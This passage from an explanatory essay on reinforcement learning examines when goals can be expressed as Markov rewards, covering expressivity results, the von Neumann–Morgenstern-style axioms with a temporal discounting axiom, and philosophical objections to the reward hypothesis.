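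Abel and colleagues used this argument in 2021, with unnamed states and actions, to prove that some sets of policies have no Markov reward. They also show that changing the discount factor or the way the agent moves between the two states would not help. An agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by improving its action in one state at a time. If a reward ranks all the acceptable policies highest, none of these improvements can lead from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable one. The agent must therefore be able to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing one state's action at a time, without leaving the acceptable set. The two flag policies differ at both stations, so every route between them passes through a policy with matching flags, which is outside the set.

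"Always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for the same reason. If "always left" and "always up" are both best wherever the robot starts, then both moves are best in every square, so zigzagging is also best. In another example from Abel and colleagues, a robot must circle an obstacle, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Moving clockwise is right only if the robot was already going that way, and its position doesn't show which way it was going. A reward that makes both full circuits optimal also makes it optimal to step back and forth between two squares.

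A designer can also ask for a distinction that never shows in the agent's behavior. If the can-collecting robot starts with a high battery and always waits when the battery is high, the battery never runs low. No reward function can make the robot's reward depend on what it would have done with a low battery. The problem in this case seems to be the designer's request.

### A program that finds the reward

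Abel and colleagues give a method to decide whether a suitable reward exists. As in the power grid case, a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that reflect how often the policy takes each action in each state. A program calculates the weights and treats the rewards as unknowns. The requirement that all acceptable policies have the same return then becomes a set of linear equations, and the requirement that every other policy return at least ε less becomes a set of linear inequalities. Linear programming, a standard technique for such problems, finds the rewards within a given range that make ε as large as possible. If the largest possible ε is 0, no suitable reward exists.

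It is enough to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state, because any sequence of improvements from an unacceptable policy to the best one has to enter the acceptable set. With 20 states and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion policies, which would normally be too many to compare, but two acceptable policies have at most 80 such neighbors. This method only works if the rewards can take any value. If they can only be 0 or 1, for instance, a related version of the problem is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

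The program needs the environment's transition probabilities and a list of acceptable policies. A designer who already knows both has less need for a learning agent, so the method is more useful for studying what rewards can express than for everyday design.

Abel and colleagues used it that way in small random worlds, most of them with four states and three actions. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the program on them. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, so the flags aren't isolated cases. More sets had a suitable reward under the looser standard, and the share that did fell as the policies in a set became more different from one another. The experiment doesn't show how often a reward can't express what a designer wants, because a designer's acceptable policies probably resemble each other more than randomly drawn ones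 do.

### One task in two buildings

A task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Suppose a robot starts in the left or right room of a building with equal probability. In each room it can press a red button, which keeps it there, or a blue button, which moves it to the other room. In a second building, the buttons' effects are swapped. The task in both buildings is to press red in the left room and blue in the right room.

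In the first building, a robot that does this ends up in the left room and stays there, so a reward of 1 for being in the left room and −1 for being in the right one expresses the task. In the second building, the same behavior leads to the right room, so the rewards have to be reversed. Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer has to know exactly which environment the agent will face. Their example supports this only for rewards that depend on the room alone, because a reward of 0 for pressing the correct button and −1 for pressing the wrong one works in both buildings. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards based on actions. If the designer can list the possible environments, the same program can search for one reward that works in all of them by combining the equations and inequalities from each.

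### Starting from outcomes

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. Since the world involves chance, the preference has to cover probability distributions over histories, which they call prospects. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the prospects it leads to are always better. The goal is defined without reference to the environment, which only determines which prospects the agent can bring about. They object to defining a goal as a set of policies, because an agent would then need little intelligence except to carry out a policy that someone has already chosen.

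Bowling and colleagues then ask what conditions such a preference must meet for a reward to express it. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility in the 1940s. The examples concern a robot that brings its owner coffee, tea or nothing.

| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | The owner can't have no view about coffee and tea |
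| Transitivity | Preferences don't go in circles | If coffee beats tea and tea beats nothing, coffee beats nothing |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | If coffee beats tea, an even chance of coffee or nothing beats an even chance of tea or nothing |
| Continuity | A prospect that lies between two others is as good as some gamble between them | Tea is as good as some chance of coffee and otherwise nothing |

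Together, these four conditions guarantee that the owner ranks prospects by the expected value of some utility u. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains how to construct u. The best outcome gets a utility of 1, the worst gets 0, and everything in between gets its break-even probability. If tea is as good as a 70% chance of coffee, tea has a utility of 0.7.

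The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns time. Let t be a single step, such as a five-minute wait, and let A and B be any two futures that might follow. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. The wait may make the choice between coffee and tea matter less, but it has to shrink every such difference by the same factor.

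Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two gambles, without using utilities. If γ(t) is 1, an even chance of "wait, then coffee" or "tea now" must be exactly as good as an even chance of "wait, then tea" or "coffee now". Both gambles contain one wait, one coffee and one tea, and the owner shouldn't care which drink the wait delays. If γ(t) is 0.9, the odds in both gambles are 10 to 9 in favor of the outcome with the wait.

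### The theorem

Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) for each kind of step such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h is the step t followed by the history h, and the empty history has a utility of 0. Suppose waiting has a reward of −0.1 and a discount of 0.9. Tea after a wait is then worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.53.

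The harder half of the proof takes a few lines. The first four axioms give the utility function u. Let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. Applying the fifth axiom with h as one future and the empty history as the other gives u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the formula.

Here the discount γ may vary from step to step, whereas standard algorithms use one value throughout. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had earlier derived nearly the same formula from a simpler axiom, memorylessness, which requires that the past never change which of two futures is better. Their version lets γ(t) exceed 1, so a step can also make the future matter more.

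They show that if only the starting and final states matter, the reward simplifies to the change in a potential, as in the shaping formula from the navigation case with γ = 1. For a traveler who cares only about ending up near home, the reward for each step is how much closer to home it brings them.

Bowling and colleagues also provide an algorithm that computes r and γ from someone's preferences. It calculates γ(t) as u(t·t)/u(t) − 1, using the utility of taking the same step twice. This divides by zero whenever the step has no reward, which is the case for nearly every step under the failure reward for pole balancing. Following the step with any history whose utility isn't zero, instead of repeating the step, would avoid the problem.

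### A reward with a complete memory

The first four axioms are already enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. When the step t follows the history h, the agent receives

u(h·t) − u(h)

so each reward is the amount by which the latest step raises the utility of everything so far. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the full history.

Suppose the owner likes variety. One coffee is worth 1, two coffees 1.2, and a coffee followed by a tea 1.8. After a first coffee, a second earns the robot 0.2 and a tea earns it 0.8. The reward for a drink depends on what came before, so the reward isn't Markov unless the state records the earlier drink.

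Bowling and colleagues say that the hypothesis holds trivially in this form. They add the fifth axiom because an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. In practice, a small part of the history is often enough. For the flags, the state only needs to record the last color, and the robot can get a reward of 1 whenever the color changes.

### Wishes that conflict with the fifth axiom

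Without that record, the flag task violates the fifth axiom. The better flag at B is the one whose color was not used at A. Whatever the owner thinks of the two flags at B by themselves, one of the possible flags at A must therefore reverse that preference or create one where there was none, and multiplying by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 cannot do either.

Most kinds of risk aversion about the total reward have the same problem. Suppose someone values an undiscounted total by its square root. If they have earned nothing so far, they prefer a sure 7, which has a utility of about 2.65, to an even chance of 0 or 16, which has an expected utility of 2. If they have already earned 9, the sure 7 brings the total to 16, with a utility of 4. The gamble brings it to 9 or 25, with utilities of 3 and 5, so its expected utility is also 4 and they are indifferent. That indifference would require γ(t)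 to be 0, but they still prefer a further 7 to nothing, which would require γ(t) to be positive.

There is one exception among concave utilities (apart from a straight line, which involves no risk aversion) if rewards can be of any size. Let G be an undiscounted total of rewards that are never negative, and let its utility be 1 − e^(−αG), where a larger α means more caution. If a step earns r and the rest of the history earns G, then

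1 − e^(−α(r + G)) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr)(1 − e^(−αG))

This has the form of the theorem, with 1 − e^(−αr) as the new reward for the step and γ(t) = e^(−αr) as its discount. When α = 0.1, rewards of 4 and then 5 give 0.330 + 0.670 × 0.393 = 0.593, which is also the utility of their total, 9.

The formula works because this kind of caution doesn't depend on how much the agent has already earned. It is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that a new reward can't change the attitude to risk, because the theorem assumes a fixed discount and the formula's discount varies with the reward. A step that lost reward would have a γ(t) above 1, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow but Bowling and colleagues don't. The formula would fail if the original rewards were discounted, because a delay would shrink the stakes and make the agent less cautious.

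The pole balancer is an example. Apart from a constant multiple, its discounted survival return is 1 − 0.99ᴷ, which equals 1 − e^(−αK) with α of about 0.01. Discounting therefore produced this attitude to risk without anyone choosing it.

### Wishes that conflict with the other axioms

Strict priorities violate continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a prospect worse than every safe one. For example, the outcome might be a meltdown, while a sunny day and a rainy day are both safe and the sunny day is better. Continuity then requires some gamble between a sunny day and a meltdown to be exactly as good as a rainy day. No such gamble exists, because any chance of a meltdown makes the gamble worse than a rainy day, and without that chance it is just a sunny day, which is better.

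The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, the other three axioms lead to a list of utilities instead of a single one. The better of two prospects is the one with the higher first number, and later numbers matter only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this to tasks with many steps, where each step earns a short list of rewards. They find that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward.

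Few designers are likely to want this. Two policies hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the choice between them would nearly always depend on the first number alone. A robot with strict safety priorities would give up any amount of useful work to avoid a one-in-a-trillion increase in the chance of an accident.

Limits on an average violate independence. Suppose a grid operator allows a blackout risk of at most 1% a month and prefers the cheaper policy within that limit. The first column of the table compares two policies, and the second compares them after each is mixed half and half with a careful policy that costs 20 million and has no risk.

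| | By itself | Mixed with the careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate policy | 1% risk, 15 million | 0.5% risk, 17.5 million |
| Cheap policy | 2% risk, 10 million | 1% risk, 15 million |
| Better option | Moderate, because cheap breaks the limit | Cheap, because both meet the limit |

Mixing both policies with the same third policy has reversed the preference. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure and a similar one in which continuity fails.

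They also blame the fifth axiom for a case in which chance first gives an agent 0 or 1 and the agent then adds either 0 or 1. If a designer subtracts a large enough multiple of the variance from the average total, the best policy is to choose the opposite of what chance gave, so that the total is always 1. A reward can single out this policy if the first result is added to the state. But a variance penalty also violates independence, which no addition to the state can fix. If the penalty is three times the variance, a sure 1 is better than a sure 0. This preference reverses when each is mixed half and half with a sure 0, because the first becomes a gamble with a score of 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, while the second still scores 0.

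Some researchers respond by narrowing the independence axiom. Many learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for acting less predictably. Under the usual axioms, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, so preferring randomness violates them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies independence only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices. The bonus then follows from the axioms.

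### Seventeen ways to state an objective

If one Markov reward isn't enough, a designer can choose from many alternatives. Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 of them in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The table lists some of the main ones, starting with the less expressive.

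| How the designer scores a policy | Example of what this can't express |
|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Flags of different colors |
| Discounted reward from a reward machine | Leaving a room eventually, no matter when |
| Average reward | Anything that happens only at the start |
| Probability of satisfying a temporal logic formula | A strict order of three policies whose outcomes are certain |
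| Average of any function of the whole history | Reaching a goal with at least 50% probability, with no credit for more |
| Any function of several expected returns | Some strict priorities |
| Any ranking of lists of expected returns | A preference about states the agent never reaches |

The second row depends on a difference between discounted and undiscounted scores. A robot with a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the room at each step is certain to leave eventually, so a temporal logic formula gives it the same score as one that walks straight out. A robot that never leaves scores 0. With discounting, the score approaches that of never leaving as the probability of leaving shrinks toward zero. If all the robots that leave had the same discounted score, the robot that stays would therefore have that score too.

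Reward machines, average reward and temporal logic, in the middle rows, can't be ranked by expressiveness, because each can express something that neither of the others can. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists average reward as more expressive than Markov reward. Subramani and colleagues prove that average reward is also less expressive in one respect, because it ignores everything that happens before the agent settles into its long-run behavior.

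The first four axioms guarantee only that a ranking of prospects can be expressed with a function of the whole history. In an environment with finitely many possible histories, any ranking that such a function can't produce violates independence or continuity. Subramani and colleagues therefore wonder whether there is much to gain from more expressive options. They suspect that none of the most expressive options is practical to optimize in general, and some require one reward for every possible transition.

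The comparison covers only policies that depend on the current state of the environment, which is why a function of expected returns can express so much in the hierarchy. With enough rewards, the expected returns determine how often the policy takes each action in each state, and those frequencies fully describe a policy without memory. They do not fully describe a policy that depends on the past, and a reward machine can distinguish two such policies that have the same expected returns under every Markov reward.

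### Values that people can't compare

The dispute about the hypothesis is now about whether reasonable goals satisfy the axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call the hypothesis the third dogma of their field, though they add that it doesn't really deserve the name. (Abel also co-wrote the 2021 paper and the five-axiom theorem.) They mainly question the completeness axiom. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some values, such as justice and mercy, may not be comparable in the abstract, just as a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as length or mass. An everyday example is comparing a walk on the beach with a good breakfast.

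Many people who can't choose between the walk and the breakfast would still be unable to choose if the walk included finding a coin on the beach. If they found the two exactly equal, the coin would make the walk better. So a defender of the claim can't explain their indecision by saying that they find the two equally good.

The better reply is that an agent that has to act will do one thing or the other, and its designer can accept either. With a partial ranking, the designer can leave some pairs out and look for a reward that respects the rest. The reward will still rank the options in those pairs, and when chance is involved it will also set an exchange rate between them. Three kilometers of beach will be worth some number of breakfasts, although nobody decided how many. This may be harmless in choices about breakfast, but it may matter more in choices about justice.

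Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also object to independence, citing a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a common version, people choose between a sure million dollars and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the sure million. They then choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, and many take the chance at five million. The two choices differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which yields a million in the first choice and nothing in the second. According to independence, that shared part shouldn't affect which option people prefer.

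The puzzle is good evidence about how people behave but weaker evidence about goals. Bowling and colleagues reply to such findings by distinguishing people's behavior from what they are trying to achieve. Independence also doesn't rule out all caution. Someone who values a total by its square root satisfies independence and fails only the fifth axiom, so a reward can express that caution if the state includes the running total.

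The argument for independence is strongest for decisions spread over time. Suppose the grid operator tosses a coin each month to choose between the cheap policy with a 2% risk and the careful one with none, so that the average risk meets the 1% limit. When the coin selects the cheap policy, the operator can justify the 2% risk only by saying that the coin might have landed the other way. Bowling and colleagues find it hard to accept that the right way to continue should depend on events that didn't happen. Their objection is convincing for a single month, but over many years the careful months do happen, and a regulator who checks the long-run blackout record has a sensible reason to set the limit on an average.

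### An argument from biology

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) argues that living things violate two of the axioms. Completeness fails because evolution fills different niches with organisms that nobody can rank against each other, such as grass and grasshoppers. Independence fails because an animal's drives work as limits, such as the need to keep its temperature or acidity within bounds. If the goal is to gather food within a survival budget, for example, foraging only half the time can be best. Hamidi and Deacon concede that having many drives isn't a problem in itself, because a designer can include in the state the context that shifts the drives' weights.

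The first argument is about evolution. It may be impossible to rank grass against grasshoppers, but no individual organism needs to do so. Hamidi and Deacon say that they aren't contesting the hypothesis on its own terms. The second argument depends on treating a lethal limit as a limit on an average. An animal dies when its temperature actually goes too high, and a reward can penalize that directly. Independence fails only if the animal aims to keep its probability of death below a fixed figure and doesn't care how far below, which seems an odd goal for an animal.

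### "Reward is enough" is a different claim

"Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception and language, can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. This proposal is about where abilities come from, while the reward hypothesis is about which goals can be expressed as rewards. Either could be true without the other. A squirrel that maximizes its food supply might develop memory and planning even if some human goals can't be written as rewards. And even if every goal could be written as a reward, maximizing reward might not explain how humans came to speak.

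Critics have attacked the 2021 proposal on both grounds. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that reward maximization fails to explain what scientists observe about intelligence and is an unhelpful way to study it. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in the same year that agents need several rewards rather than a single number, especially where safety matters. Only the second criticism bears on the reward hypothesis. It is strongest when the designer's aims involve strict priorities or limits, since aims that can be combined in a weighted sum need only a single reward.

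### Does a larger state make the claim empty?

A skeptic can object that no example could refute the hypothesis if its defenders can always change the definition of the state to fit the goal. They add the current step to the state when a reward can't express the soup recipe, and the last color when it can't express the flags. Defining a goal as a single desired policy makes the hypothesis almost as hard to refute, since a reward for copying the policy nearly always exists.

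Abel and colleagues avoid this in their 2021 paper by fixing the state in advance and asking what a reward can express with it. Bowling and colleagues let the designer see more than the agent does. The preference then covers the designer's observations, which can include a memory that the agent lacks, and the designer computes the reward and sends it to the agent at each step. The theorem still holds, but the agent may receive different rewards in situations that look the same to it, like the cook that had no record of its progress.

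The objection that the hypothesis is empty is partly fair. Once the reward may depend on the whole history, it just divides the utility of that history across time steps, and the hypothesis has no content beyond the first four axioms. But those axioms do exclude some goals. Adding information to the state helps only when a goal violates the fifth axiom. It doesn't help with the grid operator's reliability threshold, strict priorities, or values that the designer refuses to compare.

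Enlarging the state, though described as "trivial", can also greatly increase the number of states. Adding the last flag's color at most doubles the number, but recording which of 50 rooms a robot has already cleaned multiplies it by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.
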